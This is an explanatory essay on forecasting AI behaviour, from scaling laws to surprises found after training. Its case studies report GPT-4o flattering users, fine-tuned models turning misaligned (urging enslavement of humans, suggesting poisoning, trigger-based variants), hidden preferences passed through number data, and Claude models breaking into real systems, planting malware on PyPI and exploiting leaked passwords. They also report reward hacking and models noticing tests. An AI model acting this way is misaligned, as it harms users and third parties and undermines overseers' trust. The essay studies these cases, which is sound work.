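Good behaviour from today's models will not persuade everyone. The Anthropic researcher evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about later ones. On the other side, *unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for offering no theory that data could refute.

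Both sides could record predictions before a model is trained. Developers might leave one subject, such as money, out of all alignment training. They would name the aim they intend, such as serving a client's interests, and the most likely substitute, such as winning the client's approval. Both sides would then predict how often the trained model will follow each aim when the two conflict in questions about money. A separate team would write the questions after training, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, and several training runs would show how much the results depend on the random seed. The model would also need to be unable to tell that it was being tested, which is difficult to arrange.

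If such forecasts proved accurate for many omitted subjects, and remained so as models became more capable, developers could fairly claim to predict what training will make a model aim at. The comparison with natural selection would then lose most of its force. Yudkowsky and Soares would have strong evidence for their view if models behaved well on familiar subjects but, on the omitted ones, followed substitutes that nobody had forecast, and did so more often as they became more capable. Neither result could prove what an AI far more capable than people would do, but a trend in one direction would be much better evidence than an analogy. There is little evidence so far. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence about how well their methods work as models grow, and Chen and colleagues tested theirs only on moderately larger models.

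## What can be forecast about a model before it is trained

Developers already predict a large model's loss before they have finished training it, usually accurately, by fitting a curve to the losses of smaller models and extending the curve to the planned size. The loss is much less informative about what the model will be able to do and whether it will behave well, which most people would rather know.

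Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate a language model's loss using the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on "chocolate" is minus the natural logarithm of that token's probability, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50 percent and 2.30 for 10 percent. The loss on a whole text, also called *log-perplexity*, is the average over its tokens.

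### Extending the curve

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's loss fell along smooth curves as they increased the number of weights, the amount of text or the computing power. Some of these curves held across a more than ten-million-fold increase. With plenty of text, doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5 percent.

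Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that combines weights and text:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can always predict the next word. The second term is the loss added by having too few weights, and the third is the loss added by having too little text. A and B set the size of these two terms, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The researchers obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28 from more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion weights.

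They then trained a much larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

1.69 + 406.4 / (70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 trillion)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many weights but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, which took about the same computing power. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or about 1.99, for Gopher, so Chinchilla should be the better model. Chinchilla did score higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, with 67.6 percent to Gopher's 60.0.

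The 2020 curves had supported building models more like Gopher. They implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make a model about 5.5 times as large and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and the amount of text should each be about 3.2 times as large. A curve that fits small models very well can still be a poor guide to building a large one.

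The constants in the newer formula were not quite right either. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, recovered data points from one of DeepMind's graphs and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2,085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The two sets of constants give these losses for a model of Chinchilla's size and one of Llama 3.1 405B's size:

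| Weights and tokens | DeepMind's constants | Refitted constants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion and 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | 1.974 | 0.037 |
| 405 billion and 15.6 trillion | 1.819 | 1.893 | 0.074 |

Neither figure in the second row is a forecast of Llama's actual loss, because Meta used different text and a different vocabulary. The two figures differ by twice as much as those in the first row, and by more than the predicted gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. Companies can reduce this uncertainty by fitting curves to their own models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.

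### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. Shortly after training started, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It did this by fitting a curve to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and GPT-4's final loss matched the prediction almost exactly.

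OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI found that the average of the negative logarithms of the pass rates roughly follows a simple curve, although the pass rates don't. Suppose a small model solves a certain problem 2 percent of the time, which gives a negative logarithm of 3.91. If that number halves with every tenfold increase in computing power, the pass rate rises from 2 percent to 14, then 38, then 61. A model that nearly always fails can therefore still provide useful evidence, as long as it sometimes succeeds.

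If a model never solves a problem, its success rate is zero, which has no logarithm. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. Its forecast was very accurate for the one group it chose to show. OpenAI says its forecasts for the other groups were nearly as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

The trend reversed on another test, in which the model reads about a bet someone took and how it turned out, then judges whether taking it was a good decision given the odds. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, apparently because the outcome misled them more. Extending that trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4, but it got nearly all of the questions right.

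Outsiders could not repeat any of these forecasts, because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size, training data or computing power.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". For example, versions of GPT-3 with up to several billion weights could solve almost none of the arithmetic problems in one test, but the version with 13 billion did much better. The paper collects dozens of examples. If jumps like these are common, extending a curve from smaller models won't help much with forecasting, since a flat line near zero doesn't show when it will rise.

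*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) attributes the apparently sudden emergence of abilities in larger models to how tasks are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model scores only if it gets all of them right. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting one step right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
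|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all ten right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 10.7% | 34.9% | 59.9% |

A developer who gave 100 such tasks to models at the 50 and 60 percent levels would probably see no successes with the first and at most one or two with the second, and might conclude that neither had the ability. If the developer scored each step separately, the models' steady improvement from left to right would be obvious.

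When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, most of the sudden jump in its scores became a gradual rise. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. Harsh enough scoring also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly.

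That explains many of the jumps well, but it doesn't make task success easy to forecast. If a developer predicts that the next model will get 90 percent of steps right, give or take two points, the predicted success rate on a ten-step task runs from 28 to 43 percent. People often care about this all-or-nothing score because a single error can ruin the result, as one wrong digit in an account number can ruin a bank transfer.

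Some jumps in ability may be real. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models of several sizes at many points during training. On some tests, including exam questions and arithmetic word problems, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below a certain level, and then improved. The pattern remained when the researchers used smoother scores. Models with the same loss also performed similarly whatever their size, which is encouraging for forecasting abilities from loss. But a forecaster would need to know the threshold, and the researchers found it by training models on both sides of it.

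### From the loss to a test score

Meta used two steps to predict the largest Llama 3 model's score on a set of school science questions, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes. Its researchers first predicted the model's loss on the correct answers, then used the relationship between that loss and accuracy in other models to predict the score. The prediction extrapolated over a ten-thousand-fold range of computing power and was only slightly too low.

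Predicting a model's score from its loss can easily go wrong on multiple-choice questions. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 30 percent gets the question right if each of the three wrong answers has 20 percent, but not if one of them has 40. Its loss on the right answer is 1.20 in both cases. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) identified this as a major reason why such scores are hard to forecast. A forecast has to include how the probability of each wrong answer, as well as the right one, will change as models grow.

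Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data and found that scores improved predictably with the loss in only 39 percent of cases. In others, scores improved in jumps, moved erratically or got worse. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on different text, could turn one pattern into another. Meta's and OpenAI's successful forecasts are impressive but may not be typical, and OpenAI excluded the problems that its method couldn't handle.

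Forecasters can also extrapolate directly from the scores of released models, without using the loss. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by the start of 2026 the best AI agents would fix 87 percent of the software bugs in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The best published score at that point was about 81 percent. The forecast was respectable for one made almost a year ahead, though the agents' developers were also working hard to raise that particular score.

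Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, which cuts such trends short. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, puts models and tests on a single scale. In simplified form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. One more unit of ability raises the score to 73 percent, and two units raise it to 88. The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests together, so a forecaster can track ability on one scale even as individual benchmarks are replaced. Under this formula, steady growth in ability can look sudden on a single test, because the score rises from 2 percent to 98 as ability goes from four units below the test's difficulty to four above.

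Ability has not improved at a steady rate, however. The research group Epoch AI, which publishes an index based on this method, reports in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began around the time companies started training models to reason at length before answering. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been far too low within a couple of years.

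### Large gains without a lower loss

Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. A scaling law for pre-training does not cover these.

OpenAI's own models show how large the effect can be. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies use the loss to help set shared safety limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that the loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning. (This is Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws.) The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, reproduces his comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses Anthropic's version of Epoch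 AI's index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but ranks third on the index. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Their losses are nearly equal, but they scored 130, 133 and 140, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

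The loss is still useful when combined with other information. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov predicted the index scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights from their loss after pre-training and their release date, which together accounted for about 90 percent of the variation. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall, so roughly half of the progress came without improvement in the loss.

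A model's release date is a proxy for what developers had learned about post-training by then, so using it to forecast next year's models means assuming that developers will keep learning at the same rate. Ivanov is also unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models.

A model's loss need not track its ability. Ivanov points out that a model that never produced the letter Z could have any level of ability and still have an infinite loss. The loss would be infinite because the model would assign some correct tokens a probability of zero. No company would build such a model by accident, but the link between loss and ability depends on developers continuing to train models in roughly the usual way. They might have reason to change their methods if governments began to regulate loss.

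### When the recipe changes

A scaling law holds for a particular recipe, meaning a given architecture, kind of text and training procedure. When developers find a better recipe, they have to fit the constants again. This limits forecasting because recipes change quickly. Kaplan states that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including some that were the most capable at the time.

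This is a serious problem for people outside the companies who forecast abilities from computing power. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, what takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in two years. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gave an earlier estimate of only 2.8-fold a year. Over three years, the first estimate compounds to a 216-fold reduction and the second to about 22-fold, so a forecaster who used the wrong one would be off by a factor of nearly ten.

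Developers are much better placed to make these forecasts because they know their own recipes and can rerun the small experiments. But a new technique may help large models more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with made-up numbers, in which a change to the architecture makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A team that tested the change only at the smaller size would think it hardly worth adopting, and would badly underestimate a large model that used it.

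OpenAI's losses are a clear example of a trend that broke. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Nine months at the new rate lowered it by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The size of the break is uncertain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test data are limited, but Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is probably real.

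If it is real, it doesn't mean that any scaling law failed. OpenAI may well have predicted the loss of each new model accurately from small versions trained with the new recipe. But nobody could have predicted from the old curve when researchers would find a better recipe, or how much better it would be.

### Scale models and trend lines

Aeronautical engineers also use small models to predict large ones. They test a miniature wing in a wind tunnel, and they know from the theory of fluids which quantities, such as the ratio of the air's momentum to its viscosity, must match those of a full-sized wing for the results to apply. AI developers have some practical rules of this kind, including the K2-Horizon team's rule for choosing a learning rate. But they have no theory that predicts where a curve will bend, so they have to train larger models to find out.

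A forecast of a model's loss under a fixed training recipe is more like a wind tunnel test than a guess. The developer systematically varies the model's size, measures the loss and commits to a predicted figure before the expensive run is over. Forecasts of what AI will be able to do in two years are much more like forecasts of house prices, because the forecaster extends a trend and hopes that whatever caused it will continue.

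Predicting particular abilities from the loss is the weakest step. Mowshowitz reports that Yudkowsky, on seeing OpenAI's graph, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's own forecast is vague, and an aircraft with a similarly vague specification would be hard to certify. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI said that models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 and that people should expect further "transformative capabilities" at about 0.68 to 0.7.

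Even curves that predicted abilities well would leave out much of what matters for safety. Researchers can draw a curve for a behaviour only if they have thought of it, can score it and have smaller models that show at least a little of it. Nobody could have plotted blackmail by AI agents against model size before models could run an email account. Disastrous failures that happen once in a million uses are also impractical to forecast this way, because testers would need about three million trials of each small model to have a good chance of seeing one.

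A curve for success at a task also doesn't show what goal the model is pursuing. A developer could have predicted the CoinRun agent's training score perfectly without knowing that it would run past the coin.

Anthropic has published a result that loosely resembles a scaling curve for good behaviour. It gave four models the same post-training and measured their misbehaviour in an automated audit, where lower scores are better. Scores fell as the pre-trained models got stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, 机器之心 reports. Kaplan considers this preliminary evidence. It covers only four models, Anthropic measured the scores after training rather than predicting them, and Fable 5.2 was also the model that most often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

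## Behaviours that were found only after training

Researchers found some behaviours by accident in models that had already finished training, so they had no trend to extrapolate. People who think AI is unpredictable often cite these discoveries, but a discovery supports that view only if well-informed people could not have predicted the behaviour.

- Had anyone forecast the behaviour in writing? People who hear about a result tend to feel that they expected it, so their memories count for little. If there was no forecast, it matters whether anyone tried to make one. Experts who considered a possibility and thought it unlikely were wrong about the model, but experts who never considered it may just have been busy with something else.
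- Could tests that existed at the time have caught it before release? If so, the developer may simply have failed to look.
- Did it come from training, or from the model's instructions and set-up? A wrong setting can make any software misbehave, as Knight Capital found.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in 2020, had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2. When a user typed a few English words with their French translations and then one more English word, GPT-3 often supplied the French, although nobody had trained it specifically to translate. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, because the model learns the task from the prompt while its weights stay the same.

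*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey from Stanford University, describes this as "surprising behavior" that was mostly absent from GPT-2. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) lists in-context learning among the advanced functions that "emerge" in large models.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) presents GPT-3 as a test of the hypothesis that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, would improve as models grew. OpenAI gave models of several sizes no examples, one example, or typically 10 to 100, and averaged their scores on 42 benchmarks. The scores rose with size even without examples, but they rose faster when the prompt contained several. OpenAI had correctly forecast the direction of the effect, but not which tasks would improve suddenly, as arithmetic did.

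Two years later, *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) found that in-context learning appears when items in the training data come in clusters and many of them are rare, as in ordinary text. The name "Dalloway" is missing from most books but appears hundreds of times in one, so a model that can pick up a new name from the page has an advantage. The same data did not produce the ability in an older kind of network. Someone who had known this in 2018 could have predicted in-context learning from the data and the architecture, but researchers found it out by studying an ability they already knew about.

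### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind most versions of ChatGPT at the time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which removed much of the problem, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

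According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check.

Two changes to a reward can each be harmless alone but together reverse which behaviour training favours. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 10 points and a flattering one 7, while users give the honest reply 4 and the flattering one 8. If the main reward counts for 80 percent of the total, honesty wins by 8.8 to 7.2. Now suppose two different changes each lower that share by 12 percentage points. Either change alone leaves honesty ahead, but both together lower the share to 56 percent, and flattery wins by 7.44 to 7.36. Training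 would then start pushing the model toward flattery.

OpenAI already knew that flattery was a risk. Its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release an update measured it. The update did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. The trial offered little reassurance, since people often like being flattered and the new reward already reflected what they liked. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later said this was "the wrong call".

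Most of the blame belongs to OpenAI's review process, because a test for flattery would have been easy to run. The company has since added one. A smaller part of the failure supports the case for unpredictability. OpenAI knew every reward it had changed but still couldn't work out the combined effect of the changes, whereas an engineer who adds two loads to a wing can calculate their joint effect before the plane flies.

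### Insecure code and advice to take sleeping pills

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues at Truthful AI, a nonprofit research group, made a discovery that is harder to blame on carelessness. They were studying whether models can describe their own habits. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for computer code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. Nothing in the data pointed out the flaws.

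Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then asked the model to rate itself out of 100. It rated the security of its code at 15 and its alignment, meaning how well its aims fit human values, at 40. To check these ratings, the researchers asked it for a napalm recipe, which it refused to provide. But in response to harmless questions, it wrote that AIs should enslave humans and suggested poisoned muffins to a user who was tired of her husband. It gave answers of this kind 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9 percent of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

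Researchers varied the training to find out what caused the behaviour. These results come from Quanta and from The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*.

| Further training | Answers to harmless questions |
|---|---|
| 6,000 examples of insecure code | Misaligned 20% of the time |
| 500 examples of insecure code | Little misalignment |
| The same requests, answered with secure code | No misalignment |
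| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for teaching | No misalignment |
| Insecure code only after a trigger in the prompt | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |
| Training to accept harmful requests | Malicious much less often than after insecure code |

The model's answers in the training data were the same in the fourth row as in the first, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. The effect apparently depended on whether it would be nasty to give someone that code.

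Before publishing, the team described various possible results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the admiration for Hitler. These ratings are better evidence than anyone's recollection of what they had expected, because the researchers gave them before the results were public. They are still weaker evidence than a forecast, since rating a result on a list is easier than thinking of it.

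A developer could have caught the problem with a few everyday questions, but probably not with the usual safety tests, which check whether a model will answer harmful requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in another model by training it on risky financial advice, but found no strong sign of it on a standard test of that kind. Trying the training on a smaller model first might not have helped either, because GPT-4o mini showed no misalignment unless the question asked for code.

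Once researchers knew about the effect, they could predict some of its details. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how similar an unmodified model's internal response to each of 822 questions was to its average response to the harmful training data. After training on that data, the model tended to give its worst answers to the questions with the most similar responses. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance (the opposite of similarity) and bad behaviour averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Li and colleagues reported the layer that gave the best result for each model, which slightly overstates how well the method predicts, but the pattern held at many layers.

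With this method, a developer could rank questions by risk before further training. But the developer would first need to suspect that training on bad code might lead to praise of Hitler, and the ranking doesn't give the rate of misbehaviour. Li and colleagues also found that changing the format of the same content, such as by rewriting medical advice as code, roughly halved the effect.

The rate of misaligned answers is hard to measure. In *Position* (2026), fine-tuning on aesthetic preferences, with nothing malicious in the data, produced misaligned answers 5.88 percent of the time, about as often as fine-tuning on some malicious datasets does. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that two models with nearly the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways, and that the rate depends on the judge and scoring threshold used. Rao and colleagues at first found that 40 good examples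 corrected a misaligned model, and that the model then resisted further bad training. Most of this effect disappeared when they made the good answers as short as the bad ones.

### Numbers that carry a preference

In the same year, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data that has nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure and repeat it:

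1. Tell a model, the "teacher", that it loves wolves.
2. Have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Train a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on 10,000 of these replies.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and, in one version of the experiment, in 50.4 percent afterwards. Researchers call this *subliminal learning*.

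It sounds like magic, but a model with two weights can do it. Suppose that

number output = w₁ + w₂

fondness for wolves = w₁

and that both weights start at 0. Someone makes the teacher fond of wolves by raising its w₁ to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. The student starts from 0 and trains only to match that number output. Both weights affect the output equally, so gradient descent raises them equally and stops when each reaches 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's fondness for wolves, although its training data contained only numbers. If a third weight controlled the fondness instead, the same training would leave it unchanged.

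Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for larger networks. Under certain conditions, training a student on a teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher if both started with the same weights. The proof concerns ordinary gradient descent, so someone could probably have worked it out years earlier. Subliminal learning may therefore have been predictable in principle, though nobody is known to have predicted it.

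Knowing the general reason has not made the details easy to predict. Nief and colleagues used *LoRA*, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. With the smallest add-on they compared, the student mentioned wolves only 1.0 percent of the time, less often than before training. The 50.4 percent figure came from using a larger add-on and a system prompt that called the model Qwen, its real name, in both training and testing. The rate fell to 19.9 percent when only the test prompt called it ChatGPT, and reached 97.9 percent when both prompts did.

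Researchers also keep revising the rules for when the effect occurs. Cloud and colleagues' results suggested that the teacher and student must start from the same weights. Nief and colleagues found no effect when they trained all the weights instead of an add-on. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, concluded that the effect requires an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. A few months later, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to all three rules in small models, though the rule about starting weights was still a good approximation. Among students whose preference rose above that of every comparison model, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points when the teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when they had different starting weights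 and had seen their training text in a different order.

Blank and colleagues found one way to predict which preferences will transfer. They pushed the original model's internal state towards each of 16 animals and recorded how often it then named that animal. This frequency had a correlation of 0.75 with how strongly student models picked up each preference. Preferences for the four animals that the model never named when pushed towards them did not transfer.

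Inspecting the training data would not have revealed the problem. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues asked other AI models to look for the hidden preference in the numbers, and that none of their methods found it. Testing the student is easy if the tester thinks to ask about animals, but a company that trains a model on another model's outputs would have to guess which of the teacher's many traits to ask about.

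### Claude on the real internet

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed a more serious discovery, that Claude models close to release had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August and published a fuller assessment in September.

In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a secret. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but an outside partner had set up the test wrongly and left the connection open. The four incidents involved seven runs lasting 10 to 34 hours each. In the worst, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, found a free email service instead, and uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, the site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed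 the program. One of them leaked its passwords, which the model used to get into a real security company's database.

In July, Anthropic had attributed most of this to the set-up, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later decided that this explanation was too generous. When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1 percent of its steps. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue and was reckless about harm.

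Both the set-up and the training contributed. The model could not have reached anyone without the open connection. But when Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. All three faced the same situation, so the difference must come from the models. Anthropic searched the training for a single root cause and didn't find one.

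Anthropic had already described milder cases in the documents it publishes with its models. Claude Fable 5 had made excuses for fixing prices in a business simulation, and Claude Mythos Preview had gone looking for users' passwords. Anthropic therefore doesn't consider the incidents "a new kind of misalignment", but its tests before release "did not anticipate them". None of the tests had combined a hacking task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs about whether the target was real. Anthropic showed afterwards that such a test was feasible to build once someone had thought of it.

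The frequency would have been even harder to forecast. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 runs and found three incidents involving six runs, or about one run in 23,500. This rate is far below 80 percent because the conditions rarely all occurred together. A forecaster would have needed to know how often testers would leave the internet connected by mistake, as well as what the model would do if they did.

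### Grok's bad week

On July 8, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use the episode to explain why it matters that AIs are "grown". If Grok's makers didn't want this behaviour, they may have caused it while trying to change the model in some other way.

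But xAI had changed Grok's instructions shortly before, and Salvaggio has shown how much one line of a system prompt can affect Grok's manner. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in a footnote that several causes can combine in such mishaps. Someone with access to the model could separate these causes by running the same weights with the old and new instructions, then giving the new instructions to other companies' models. If the other models merely became blunter, Grok's training would be part of the cause.

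Grok had been given new instructions, so its behaviour can't clearly be attributed to training. The case is still evidence against the idea that developers can predict a model because they control its instructions, since whoever wrote the new ones presumably expected something else.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Forecast in writing? | Could existing tests have caught it? | Training or set-up? |
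|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 learning from examples | Yes, that it would improve with size | Yes, OpenAI was measuring it | Training |
| GPT-4o's flattery | The general danger, yes | Yes, but OpenAI didn't include one in its release tests | Training |
| Emergent misalignment | None known, and experts were surprised | Yes, with everyday questions, but probably not with usual safety tests | Training |
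| Subliminal learning | None known | Only if testers asked about the right trait | Training |
| Claude's break-ins | Milder forms, yes | No, but a suitable test was feasible | Both |
| Grok's "MechaHitler" posts | Unclear | Probably, by trying out the new instructions | Disputed |

Emergent misalignment is the strongest evidence of unpredictability, because experts gave their opinions before they knew the result and the controls tie the behaviour to the training data. Subliminal learning comes second, and GPT-3 hardly belongs on the list. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning were both found in models that researchers had trained in unusual ways to see what would happen, not in products that companies had released.

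### The expectations nobody remembers

All six cases are famous because they surprised people, so they can't show how often predictions fail. A developer who makes 1,000 predictions about a new model and gets 990 right will still have ten surprises. People rarely write about the correct predictions, such as that a model will answer French questions in French. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and few people remember the others. Even the survey about emergent misalignment has this problem, since a team with unsurprising results would have had little reason to run a survey.

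Some surprises go unnoticed. One of Claude's break-ins happened in January 2026, but Anthropic missed it in its first search and found it only in August. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release because more models can now tell when they are being tested. The true number of surprises could be higher or lower than the famous cases suggest.

A selected case can still refute a claim that something almost never happens. If the chance of a break-in were one in a billion per run, the chance of seeing at least one in 141,000 runs would be about 0.014 percent. The incidents are weak evidence of how well Anthropic predicts Claude's everyday behaviour, but they would rule out that kind of safety claim for those tests.

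Designed products surprise their makers too, as the Comet and Concorde did, but engineers usually learn more from those failures than from failures of trained systems. After the Comet crashes, investigators could use the theory of metal fatigue to work out which other aircraft might be at risk. OpenAI removed GPT-4o's flattery within days by restoring the old weights, which is much quicker than rebuilding a fleet, but this did not show which other combinations of rewards would cause trouble. Researchers studying subliminal learning had a proof from the start and were still revising the rules more than a year later.

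### Forecasting a kind of failure

Researchers did predict some of these behaviours in general terms. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward in a way the designers did not intend, among the problems they expected. One of their examples is a cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so switches off its own vision. Years later, AI systems that wrote software did look for ways to pass tests without solving the problem. This successful prediction counts against the claim that nobody can predict anything about trained systems.

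They predicted a kind of failure, but not which model would do it first, what trick it would use or how often. OpenAI was in the same position with flattery, and so was Anthropic with recklessness. Predicting a specific instance is much harder. Aircraft engineers do this when they calculate the load at which a wing will break. The Comet's designers foresaw metal fatigue but misjudged when it would occur.

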